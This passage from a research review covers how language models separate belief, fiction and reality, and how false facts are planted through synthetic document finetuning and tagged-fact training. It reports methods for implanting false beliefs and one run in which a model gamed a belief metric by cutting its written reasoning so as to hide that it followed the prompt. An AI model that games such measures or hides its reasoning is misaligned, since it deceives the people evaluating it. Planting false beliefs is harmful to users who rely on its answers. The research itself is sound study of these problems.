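| Mistral-7B | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Transfer is a subspace's effect on the other question as a share of its effect on its own. Steele and colleagues give a range of 89% to 95%, although OLMo-2's average is slightly below that. Random subspaces scored about 0.03. The result held at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in the 14-billion-parameter one when materials replaced colours. The researchers conclude that the model keeps values in a shared slot that does not record whose they are.

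The experiment shows that the colour and the frame are separable, but it does not rule out a mark of the frame in the activation. The swap copies only the directions that carry the colour and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including any such mark. The probe's perfect score on the colour words suggests that one may exist.

The location of the swap also matters. The results section places it at the word that names the colour, but an explanation of the method places it "at the moment of answering". If the swap happens when the model answers, a subspace that controls the next colour it outputs would naturally work for any question. Even if the swap happens at the colour word, it isn't surprising that a model represents "red" in much the same way in two clauses.

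### A router at the question

If the slot doesn't select the frame, something else must, and Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. Suppose a text in which Anna believes her cup is blue ends with "The cup is", and the model answers "red". The researchers copy a few directions into that last token from another text, about somebody's belief that a bowl is green. The answer should become "green" if these directions encode a colour, or "blue" if they select a frame, because the model would then answer according to Anna's belief.

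The answer was "blue" every time. Directions from a text about reality had the opposite effect, making the model answer a question about belief with the real colour. The other text's colour did not appear in the answer in either case.

Steele and colleagues found two routers, one for belief and one for reality, along nearly perpendicular directions, rather than a single switch with two settings. Neither router could substitute for the other. The researchers tried each router on the other's task, and the last column of the table gives the larger of the two effects as a share of the correct router's effect. Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, they had set 0.30 as the highest value they would still count as showing separate mechanisms.

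They also removed each router from ordinary runs without copying anything in. OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions fell from 0.96 to 0 without the belief router, and its accuracy on reality questions fell from 1.00 to 0.02 without the reality router. The answers moved towards the competing colour. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace made almost no difference. By contrast, when Ghosh removed truth directions, the answers that models gave in character barely changed.

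One check failed in the Qwen models. Copying belief directions into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answers. Steele and colleagues think the copied activations differ slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can also imply a belief without stating it, as in "Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see it repainted red". Steele and colleagues found that such inferred beliefs mostly use the same slot as stated ones. In models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on one kind kept 0.74 to 0.97 of its effect when applied to the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for inferred beliefs kept 0.89 of its effect on stated ones, but the subspace for stated beliefs kept only 0.47 of its effect on inferred ones.

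Inferred and stated beliefs differ in how the value reaches the slot. Changing which painter the character saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a clause about what she saw left a stated belief unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues describe fills the slot for inferred beliefs, while the text fills it directly for stated beliefs.

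This ability appears somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the test, two characters paint the same cup in different colours, a third sees only one of them, and the model has to say what colour the third thinks the cup is. Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed or relied on the order of events, while three with 7 billion succeeded in either order. Only the Qwen family was tested at both sizes. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87 in either order after seeing four solved examples. When Anna's colour conflicted with the real one, however, examples only taught it to rely on clause order.

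### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

The companion paper tests whether language models use a separate mechanism for each kind of frame. Formal theories of meaning treat hypotheticals, beliefs and tense differently, whereas the linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all open a "mental space" in which an object can have different properties. Steele and colleagues used sentences such as "In the painting, the cup is green", "Alice believes the cup is green", "Yesterday, the cup was green" and "If things were different, the cup would be green".

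They trained a subspace to control the colour in one kind of frame, such as the hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to the others. Even random subspaces of the same size changed 28% to 38% of the answers, so the researchers adjusted for this:

transfer index = (effect on other frames − random effect) / (effect on own frame − random effect)

If a subspace changes 100% of answers in its own frame and 83% in the others, and a random subspace changes 37%, the index is (83 − 37)/(100 − 37) = 0.73. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism.

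| Model | Answers changed in the trained frame | Answers changed in other frames | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.885 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Two of the three models only just reached the threshold, and subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the rest. But subspaces trained on the past also worked on the future, changing 81% to 90% of answers. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from other frames, although many theories of meaning give belief a special status.

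These three small models also failed the test with the two painters. The results are compatible because the texts in the transfer experiments state the colour outright and contain no rival colour. The evidence for a shared router therefore comes mostly from texts in which the model doesn't have to choose between frames. When Steele and colleagues copied painting directions from a text with a different colour, Qwen models switched to the colour of the painting in their own text, as expected with a router. The researchers do not report this check for every pair of frames. It also remains unclear how a model with one shared router would choose between a painting and a belief in the same text.

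#### Reasoning from a value

Another experiment tested whether a model reasons from the same colour it reports. The text gave a rule that blue or green objects go to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time, but never changed who received the object. Patching a subspace trained to change the recipient also worked every time, but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Pythia could not apply the rule.

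This complicates the idea that every later step reads from a single slot. A patch that makes a model output "red" may leave it reasoning as if the cup were blue. The text had only one frame, so the experiment doesn't show whether conclusions drawn from a supposition stay within it.

#### Frames within frames

"Alice used to believe the cup was blue" places a belief in the past. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, subspaces for past and present beliefs transferred to each other at 0.90 or more, compared with 0.03 for random subspaces, so both seem to use the same slot. The routers did not transfer at all. Steele and colleagues also found a shared slot and separate routers for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting someone has a belief about. Beliefs about beliefs seem to work this way too, though the shared slot and the separate routers were each found in only one model.

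Possibility was the exception. When models were told that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, they often answered "red" both for what the person believes and for what the person might believe. On the second question, they put 40% to 96% of the probability on "red". Models therefore do not always have a separate router for a frame that readers understand easily.

### Whether the search creates what it finds

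Distributed Alignment Search looks for directions with large effects, so it may find some that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose one unit of a network tracks the colour but doesn't affect the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. The network never uses a direction that combines the two by itself, but patching that direction will transfer the colour from one text to another, because the first unit determines how far the patch pushes the second.

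Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that inflated effects are common. They compared copying a learned direction with copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. In a task about film reviews, copying the whole activation at a verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire text, while copying one learned direction had 86%. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested in six small models.

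Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up. Just before the output, one learned direction had three times the effect of the whole activation, so the rest of the activation must have shifted the answer the opposite way by about twice the whole activation's effect. Standard training favors directions that exclude this opposing effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

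Much of the excess came from learned directions that made the last token attend more to the patched word. This is a particular worry for the router, because a direction that increases attention to the clause about Anna's belief would switch the answer to her colour even if the model doesn't ordinarily select frames that way.

Steele and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They search only linear subspaces, because more flexible methods can make almost any network appear to follow almost any procedure, and they compare every result with random subspaces. But random subspaces are not a sufficient control for the problem Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, because, unlike the learned ones, they were not trained to have a large effect. In the companion paper, a simple difference of averages and a random direction each changed 58% of answers, while four learned directions changed all of them.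 Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a difference of averages usually has nearly as much effect as the whole activation, so a gap this large calls for a comparison with the whole activation.

The pattern of effects is harder to explain as an artefact. The search optimised for control over one kind of question, but the subspace it found also controlled the other, while the two routers stayed separate under the same method. The removal experiment is even stronger evidence, because it uses ordinary runs and removing each router damaged only its own kind of answer. But it covers only two models, each with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before the removal.

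### Longer stories

The templates are few and simple, with one object, a handful of colours and a clause that announces each frame. Steele and colleagues tried some variations and found that a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", and one for "In the painting" worked for "depicts". But in the companion paper, when the text had two objects, a probe was only slightly better than chance at telling an object's own colours from the other object's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model seems to reread the value from its source when asked a question, which may become harder as the source gets further away.

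*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer stories with questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched together as the cake was moved, that one event settles the answer, so the paper uses stories in which each added person requires a different event. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on questions involving four people. With reasoning switched on, they reached 60.5% on the four-person questions.

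To see which evidence Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B used, the researchers hid individual paragraphs by blocking the models' attention to them. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Wrong answers were often right for a shorter chain of beliefs, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In those cases, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect 81% of the time in Gemma and 90% in Qwen. Such errors look like a selector choosing the wrong perspective from correctly stored material. Hiding whole paragraphs can't show whether these models have anything like a value slot.

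### When a mention is enough

Belief and reality also depend on separate components when the real answer comes from the model's memory. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on language models. In one study, the agents told Pythia-1B about people with false beliefs, such as that antibiotics treat malaria, then asked about either the belief or the facts. Switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34 and left accuracy on facts at 0.71. Switching off a different group of heads reduced accuracy on facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on beliefs to 1.00.

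This result could come from heads that copy answers from the text, which is a simpler explanation than the agents' interpretation that there is separate machinery for facts and for other people's beliefs. In these prompts, the believed answer appears in the text, but the model has to recall the true one from memory. A copying head would therefore help with beliefs even if it did not represent who believes what.

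Models do have a general tendency to repeat words from the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call it contextual entrainment. They put a single unrelated word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes, and the word became a more likely answer. Words that had appeared in the context could become 10 to 100 times as likely as before, though they usually remained improbable. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the effect for a word w, a context c and a question q as

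log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q)

which is positive when the context makes the word more likely. A lone word asserts nothing, so this effect can occur without any force at all.

What the context says still matters. "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" as the continent for Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia". *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that as models get larger, the boost from false statements shrinks and the boost from random words grows. Between the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) and the largest (13 billion), the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 in the model's raw scores, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. On the fitted curves, each doubling in size reduces the boost from false statements by about 20% and increases the boost from random words by about 16%.

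Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 11% of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the subject. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 of 1,024 heads. Misleading context raised the wrong city's average rank among possible next words from about 1,760 to 38. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290 and only slightly reduced performance on tasks such as translation and spelling correction. The heads differed by subject, so there seems to be no single component that researchers could remove to stop a model from copying from its context.

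Entrainment gives entertained content some influence on answers even in a model that separates frames perfectly, because a supposed, quoted or denied claim still puts its words in the prompt. Neither study compared asserted statements with supposed or denied ones, so it isn't known how much the framing reduces this influence. Steele and colleagues' main experiments avoid the problem by mentioning both colours.

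### A selector needs something to select by

For short texts that explicitly label what is belief, fiction or reality, the evidence favours the view that the model selects the relevant clause when it processes the question, rather than storing a tag fused with the content. The same activation directions represent the colour in both clauses, and changing the selection signal switches the answer to the other clause's colour without introducing a new one. A measure of plausibility alone could not produce this switch.

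But the directions that carry "blue" don't indicate that it is Anna's colour, so a router can select it for her only if something stored at or near the word connects the two. In Prakash and colleagues' account, the address next to each drink provides this connection. The frame information that Steele and colleagues' probe found at the colour words could do the same. If it does, the model has both a selector and a tag, with the tag stored beside the value rather than in it. Steele and colleagues suspect that their router corresponds to the pointer in a lookback, but they have not tested this. One test would be to swap only the frame information between "blue" and "red", leaving the colours and the question unchanged. If the model then gave red as Anna's colour and blue as the real one, it would be using a tag.

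These experiments test how models answer questions about a text, not how they make their own assertions. The prompt supplies even the "real" colour, so the reality router selects what the text presents as real, which may differ from what the model would otherwise treat as true. When a model lies about a fact it learned in training, the prompt may contain no clause for either answer, and nobody has shown that the same routers are involved.

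## Whether a model believes a false fact it is given or only goes along with it

Researchers can study what a model itself treats as true, and not just what a text presents as real, by giving it a false fact that conflicts with its training. They must then determine whether the model believes the fact or only goes along with it, as a debater might. Asking the model directly can't settle this, because its answer may be the same either way.

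### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. Another model generated 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and revised them.
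3. They trained Llama to predict these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it would not bring up the fact everywhere.

They compared SDF with two other methods. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each fact. The other, AlphaEdit, edits the weights in one layer, for example so that the model links cake baking with 450°F instead of 350°F.

The planted facts varied in plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air. Five concerned events the model could have read about, such as a 2022 Kansas measure to remove abortion protections, which passed in the planted version. The last five concerned events after the model's training data ended.

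### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which a planted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, and they test it in three ways.

The test of generality checks whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.

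The researchers test robustness by challenging the fact. They tell the model that it was finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, ask it to find errors in a text that states the fact, or have another model argue against the fact for four turns.

The third test compares the model's internal representation of the fact with its representation of known truths. To pass, an ordinary truth probe trained on unrelated statements must classify the planted answer as true and the original answer as false. A stricter test uses what Slocum and colleagues call adversarial probes. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more topics on which they had planted nothing. They then trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The planted true facts also came from synthetic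 documents, so the probes could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from such documents.

| Test | Persuasive prompt | Direct weight editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the fact in related tasks | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly, but less for egregious facts |
| Model keeps the fact when challenged | Often gives it up | Rarely | Mostly, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary probe reads the fact as true | Mostly, except for the most egregious facts | Rarely | Mostly, except for the most egregious facts |
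| Adversarial probe fails to detect the false fact | Rarely | Rarely | For all facts about later events and 3 of 5 about earlier ones |

The SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48% after being told that its finetuning had included something false. After the same warning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment.

A fact given in a persuasive prompt usually passes the ordinary probe test even though the model soon drops the fact under pressure, so the test can't distinguish belief from going along. A probe at the answer may pick up what suits the conversation, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for facts planted with SDF.

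Direct questions are just as unreliable a test of belief. When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly. A model can therefore learn to state a fact without connecting it to the other information it has learned.

### Where planted beliefs stayed brittle

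The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We wouldn't expect both from someone who simply believed or disbelieved the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. The gravity example fits this view and shows that a single score for belief depth can hide a contradiction between tests.

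How well SDF worked depended largely on how plausible the false fact was. The probability the original model gave the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The egregious facts also needed more varied training data. For a fictitious programming convention, the belief rate on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

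Slocum and colleagues increased Qwen3-32B's reasoning before each answer to as much as 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position on the planted facts in at most about 10% of responses. They point out that training may not have taught models to question what they know.

A web search result describing the truth was more effective, and substantially reduced belief in the planted facts. But for most kinds of fact, a false search result swayed the original model, which had never seen the synthetic documents, by a comparable amount. Since models also give up things they learned in ordinary training, giving way to a search result is only weak evidence of how firmly a model held a fact before.

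### Comparing belief with pretence

Slocum and colleagues also told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It answered direct questions accordingly, much like an SDF model, but did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then tested both models in scenarios where an answer based on the false fact would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events the model could have read about, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the SDF model did.

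Nichols and Stich drew this contrast between pretence and belief in people. The model told to pretend reasons from the pretended fact but tends not to act on it when the stakes are real. The comparison isn't perfect, because an instruction to pretend implies that the fact is false, while the SDF documents present it as true. The SDF model may cause harm simply because it has no reason to think its answer is wrong, but we would expect the same of a model that believed the fact.

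Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer asserted the facts. By contrast, training on documents that deny their own claims still implanted all but the egregious facts. The researchers suspect that training with the instruction changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. They did not check the model's activations for such a division, and a simpler explanation is that the model learned to state the facts only after that instruction.

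### Training a model to accept any tagged fact

SDF requires a new round of training for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce one model that would believe whatever fact the prompt contained. In their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, each training document follows a system prompt that states its fact inside "facts" tags. The model learns to predict the document but not the system prompt. Afterwards, the researchers put a new false fact between the tags and use the model as an ordinary chatbot.

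An ordinary model often rejects a false fact it is given. When it goes along with one, it usually names the source, with a phrase like "the provided facts state". In one comparison, untrained Qwen3-8B acted on the tagged fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of all responses did so without naming the source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore count a response towards the belief rate only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or prompt, even in its written reasoning.

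On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on documents about 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on documents about 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1. One trained model was told that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. In its reasoning, it wrote "I remember" before giving that date, then used the date to calculate the company's age.

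The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. The result also depended on model size. After the same kind of training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new facts, but it did so without naming the source at most 20% of the time, so by this measure it mostly went along with the tag.

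Naming a source doesn't always indicate disbelief. A person who read this morning that a minister had resigned may say "according to the paper" and still believe it. Trained models named the prompt as their source most often for events after their training data ended, when they had no other source. The belief rate therefore measures whether a model presents a fact as its own knowledge, which is narrower than whether it treats the fact as true.

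### Results under pressure

The trained model was closest to ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and rough estimates. It did worse on questions that assumed the true fact, such as one about ferry routes past New York's coast when the tag placed the city in the Himalayas.

In another test, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact. Across 80 facts, the original model still asserted the tagged fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact kept asserting it more often than the prompt-conditioned model did. In a study by Sturgeon and colleagues, persona-finetuned models usually retracted their characters' outdated claims when challenged.

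Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the false fact and never named the prompt as its source. This raised the share that held on to the fact to 55%, and the belief rate matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward measures almost the same thing as the belief rate, and they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

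Such a measure can mislead badly. In one of their failed runs, which used a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate by cutting its written reasoning to almost nothing, which left little text where it could reveal that it was following the prompt.

### The falsity readout

Because a model can learn to hide its source, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in its activations. They used the Jacobian lens to list the ten words each activation most strongly pointed towards, and counted how many were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words such as "false", "mistaken" and "myth". The falsity readout is this count, averaged over the tokens they examined and over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

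The table gives readouts from the end of the tagged fact, before the model has written anything.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | A false fact planted in another model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

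The original model evidently represents most tagged falsehoods as false, even though the tag presents them as facts. That would explain why it seldom asserts them as its own knowledge. But to show that a model can use a claim while representing it as false, researchers would need readouts from only the cases where the model went along with the claim. The 0.534 figure also includes the many cases where it would have rejected the claim.

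A low readout is harder to interpret. Training could have changed the activations so that the lens no longer works on them. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model and got similar results, which rules out the simplest version of this problem. Training may also have made the models less likely to flag any falsehood in a prompt. For plainly false statements in a system prompt without a tag, the readout was 1.74 in the original model and only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. With the tag, it fell almost to zero. So part of the drop comes from a general decrease in how much the models flag falsehoods in the system prompt, and the tag accounts for the rest.

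The readout also failed to predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend. The correlation between a fact's readout and how often the model held on to it was 0.03, but it should have been clearly negative if the readout measured disbelief. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37. The relationship is much clearer between models, since the original model had high readouts and almost never held on to a fact. A low readout is therefore evidence of a model's general attitude to tagged facts, but may reveal little about its attitude to any particular one.

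Even a perfect detector of disbelief could not prove that a model believes a fact, because falsity should also be low for a fact the model entertains without doubting. A reader absorbed in a novel doesn't think "false" at every sentence, and someone working through a supposition has no reason to keep rejecting it. Sutradhar and Roger compared false facts with true ones, but not with facts that a prompt asked the model to suppose. If suppositions also gave readouts near zero, the lens could not distinguish them from beliefs.

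How long the effect lasts is another clue to whether the model believes the fact. Sutradhar and Roger chose a learning rate at which the trained model asserted a false fact only when the fact was in the tag. The model therefore treats the fact as true during a conversation but not afterwards, which is close to what Stalnaker calls acceptance without belief. Yet within the conversation it often neither names the source nor surfaces words for falsity, the two signs that the ordinary model was only going along with the fact. Going along with a fact can evidently look much like believing it until the prompt changes.

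### Asking whether things are real or fictional

Planting one false fact can also weaken a model's grip on what exists. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger asked models questions such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The experiment used 24 famous fictional things and 24 newly invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite, each paired with a real thing of the same type. Reality separation is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the fictional or invented ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The table's SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on one false fact.

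| Model | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things | Separation, invented | Separation, famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The SDF models became more willing to accept as real things that were never mentioned in training, presumably because the training documents constantly treat invented people and institutions as real. They did not become more likely to reject real things, and they still identified famous fiction as fictional. This suggests that a model is less likely to accept something as real if it has learned that the thing is fictional than if it has never encountered it.

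That protection can fail when the training includes more invented material. The entity test comes from *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which calls the problem reality drift. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described hidden habits, such as self-promotion, and featured invented companies. Afterwards, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%.

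Linear probes confirmed that the separation between real and invented things had shrunk, but mainly because the average for real things fell, from 76% to 60% on the probes' scale. The average for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. The model's answers suggested that it was too ready to believe in invented things, while its activations suggested that it had become less sure of real ones. The answers and the probe results can't both directly reflect a single internal mark of what exists.

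Much of the drift seems to come from training a model that is already a chatbot. Nutter and colleagues also trained the version of the model from before its chatbot training, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. With this method, the figures were 18% for the Tyrell Corporation and 25% for Harry Potter.

Prompt-conditioned SDF probably did less damage because its tags mark when the model should treat an invented world as real, and the entity questions contained no tag. Nutter and colleagues found a similar effect when they put a fixed marker at the start of every training document. The average probability that invented things were real fell from 59% to 28%, but the habits that the documents were meant to teach also weakened by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The marker seems to have partly kept the documents' content out of the model's ordinary answers, including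 content that the researchers wanted the model to adopt.

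## What models learn from text that is labelled false or fictional

In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, a fixed marker at the start of each training document kept part of its content out of the model's ordinary answers. Plain warnings that a document is false had little effect in *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026). Models trained on documents with such warnings came to treat the documents' claims as true almost as often as models trained on documents without them.

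### Six invented claims

Mayne and colleagues made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. As in ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they generated varied documents that present each claim as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story is fabricated and that nobody should believe it. In another version, they also put reminders directly before and after every sentence that mentions the claim.

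The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of four types, some of which test whether the model is only repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model read | Where | Average belief rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | – | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings | In the prompt | 15.3% |
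| Documents with warnings | In training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the true version of events | In training | 39.9% |
| Documents without warnings | In training | 92.4% |
| Documents that deny the claim within the sentence | In training | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Training raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points without warnings and by 86.1 with them, so the warnings removed only about 4% of the effect. The reminders around each sentence made little difference. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also learned claims despite the warnings.

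When the documents are in the prompt, the model connects the warnings to the right claim and mostly answers accordingly, which shows that it can interpret them. It can attend to the warnings when answering because they are still in the prompt. After training, only the changes to the weights remain, and these evidently preserve the documents' claims about Sheeran but not the warnings.

This reverses the order in Spinoza's view of understanding, in which a reader accepts a claim first and may reject it later. The model treats the claim as false while reading it, but as true after training on it. One of the researchers said that, in people, warnings of this kind seem to cancel the illusory truth effect, which is the tendency to believe claims after seeing them repeatedly, but was unsure whether anyone had studied this over longer periods.

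Belief rates based on questions can overstate how much a falsehood affects a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked directly, the models trained on falsehoods gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a card game that draws on factual answers, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained models. Mayne and colleagues' questions are more varied than a single direct question, but their 88.6% belief rate may still not predict how often a model would act on a claim.

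### Corrections and negation inside the sentence

Adding a correction that stated what really happened, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, more than halved the belief rate. Corrections worked less well for the more plausible claims. They may help because they give the model an alternative answer to learn, which a warning alone does not.

Changing the wording helped more. Mayne and colleagues generated new documents that describe a claim as a myth and deny it in the sentence that states it, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Models trained on these mostly learned the denial. The 7% in the table is for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The model's open-ended answers denied this, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. It had no other information about Holloway, and the documents had repeatedly put his name near that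 word. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. Most of the 7% therefore seems to come from an association between words, much like the contextual entrainment that Niu and colleagues found in prompts.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes devoting 5–10% of finetuning text to fact-checked falsehoods, each with an explicit label and a correction, so that models learn to resist misinformation. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that the labels would have little effect and that the corrections would only partly compensate. But the proposal concerns claims such as "vaccines cause autism", which models have already seen people refute many times, so training on them may be less risky than training on a new claim.

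### Why training loses the warning

Even when warnings surround the sentence "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold", a model in training can predict the sentence better if its weights connect Sheeran with the medal. If the sentence instead contains "did not win", the model has to predict the denial too. This helps explain why local negation works, but not why a model cannot learn both the story and its falsity from the annotated documents.

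Mayne and colleagues argue that a model can learn to predict documents labelled false while representing their claim as false, but that training tends to make it represent the claim as true. They tested this on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained the model on documents that repeatedly warned the claim was false, and also on answers to 150 questions about the claim. The original model had written these answers, so they either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The resulting model denied the eruption in conversation, but its prediction error on new documents still fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra questions.

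In the second phase, the researchers dropped the questions and continued training on the documents. The belief rate quickly rose again. It rose most for the most plausible claims, where the warnings had also failed most clearly.

Mayne and colleagues call this explanation partial because it doesn't explain why the model tends towards "true". What the model represented after the first phase is also unclear. The 150 answers may have taught it only to deny the eruption in conversation, while its weights already connected Vesuvius with 2015. In that case, the later rise would show that the habit of denial had faded, not that the model had changed what it treats as true. Truth-probe readings at the end of each phase could help to distinguish these possibilities, although such probes have limits.

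The researchers ran another short experiment that they left out of the paper. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to predict only the document that followed. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the claim from the message instead of storing it. Sutradhar and Roger's tagged facts, which their model didn't learn to predict either, had a similarly temporary effect.

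The models responded very differently to a denial inside the sentence and a separate warning. This is evidence against a possibility that readers of the paper raised, that the models might be sensibly inferring some truth behind the denial. An elaborate denial that a prime minister met a lover in the back room of a shop can make people wonder what happened there, but both forms should then raise the same suspicion.

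Some evidence suggests that models represent planted false facts somewhat like hypotheticals, even when the training text doesn't warn that they are false. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate planted falsehoods from truths, and found that one kind of feature it used responds to hypothetical scenarios. But the probe also relied on how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. It may therefore have detected the documents' style rather than whether the model represents the facts as hypothetical.

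### Fiction labels and ordinary pretraining

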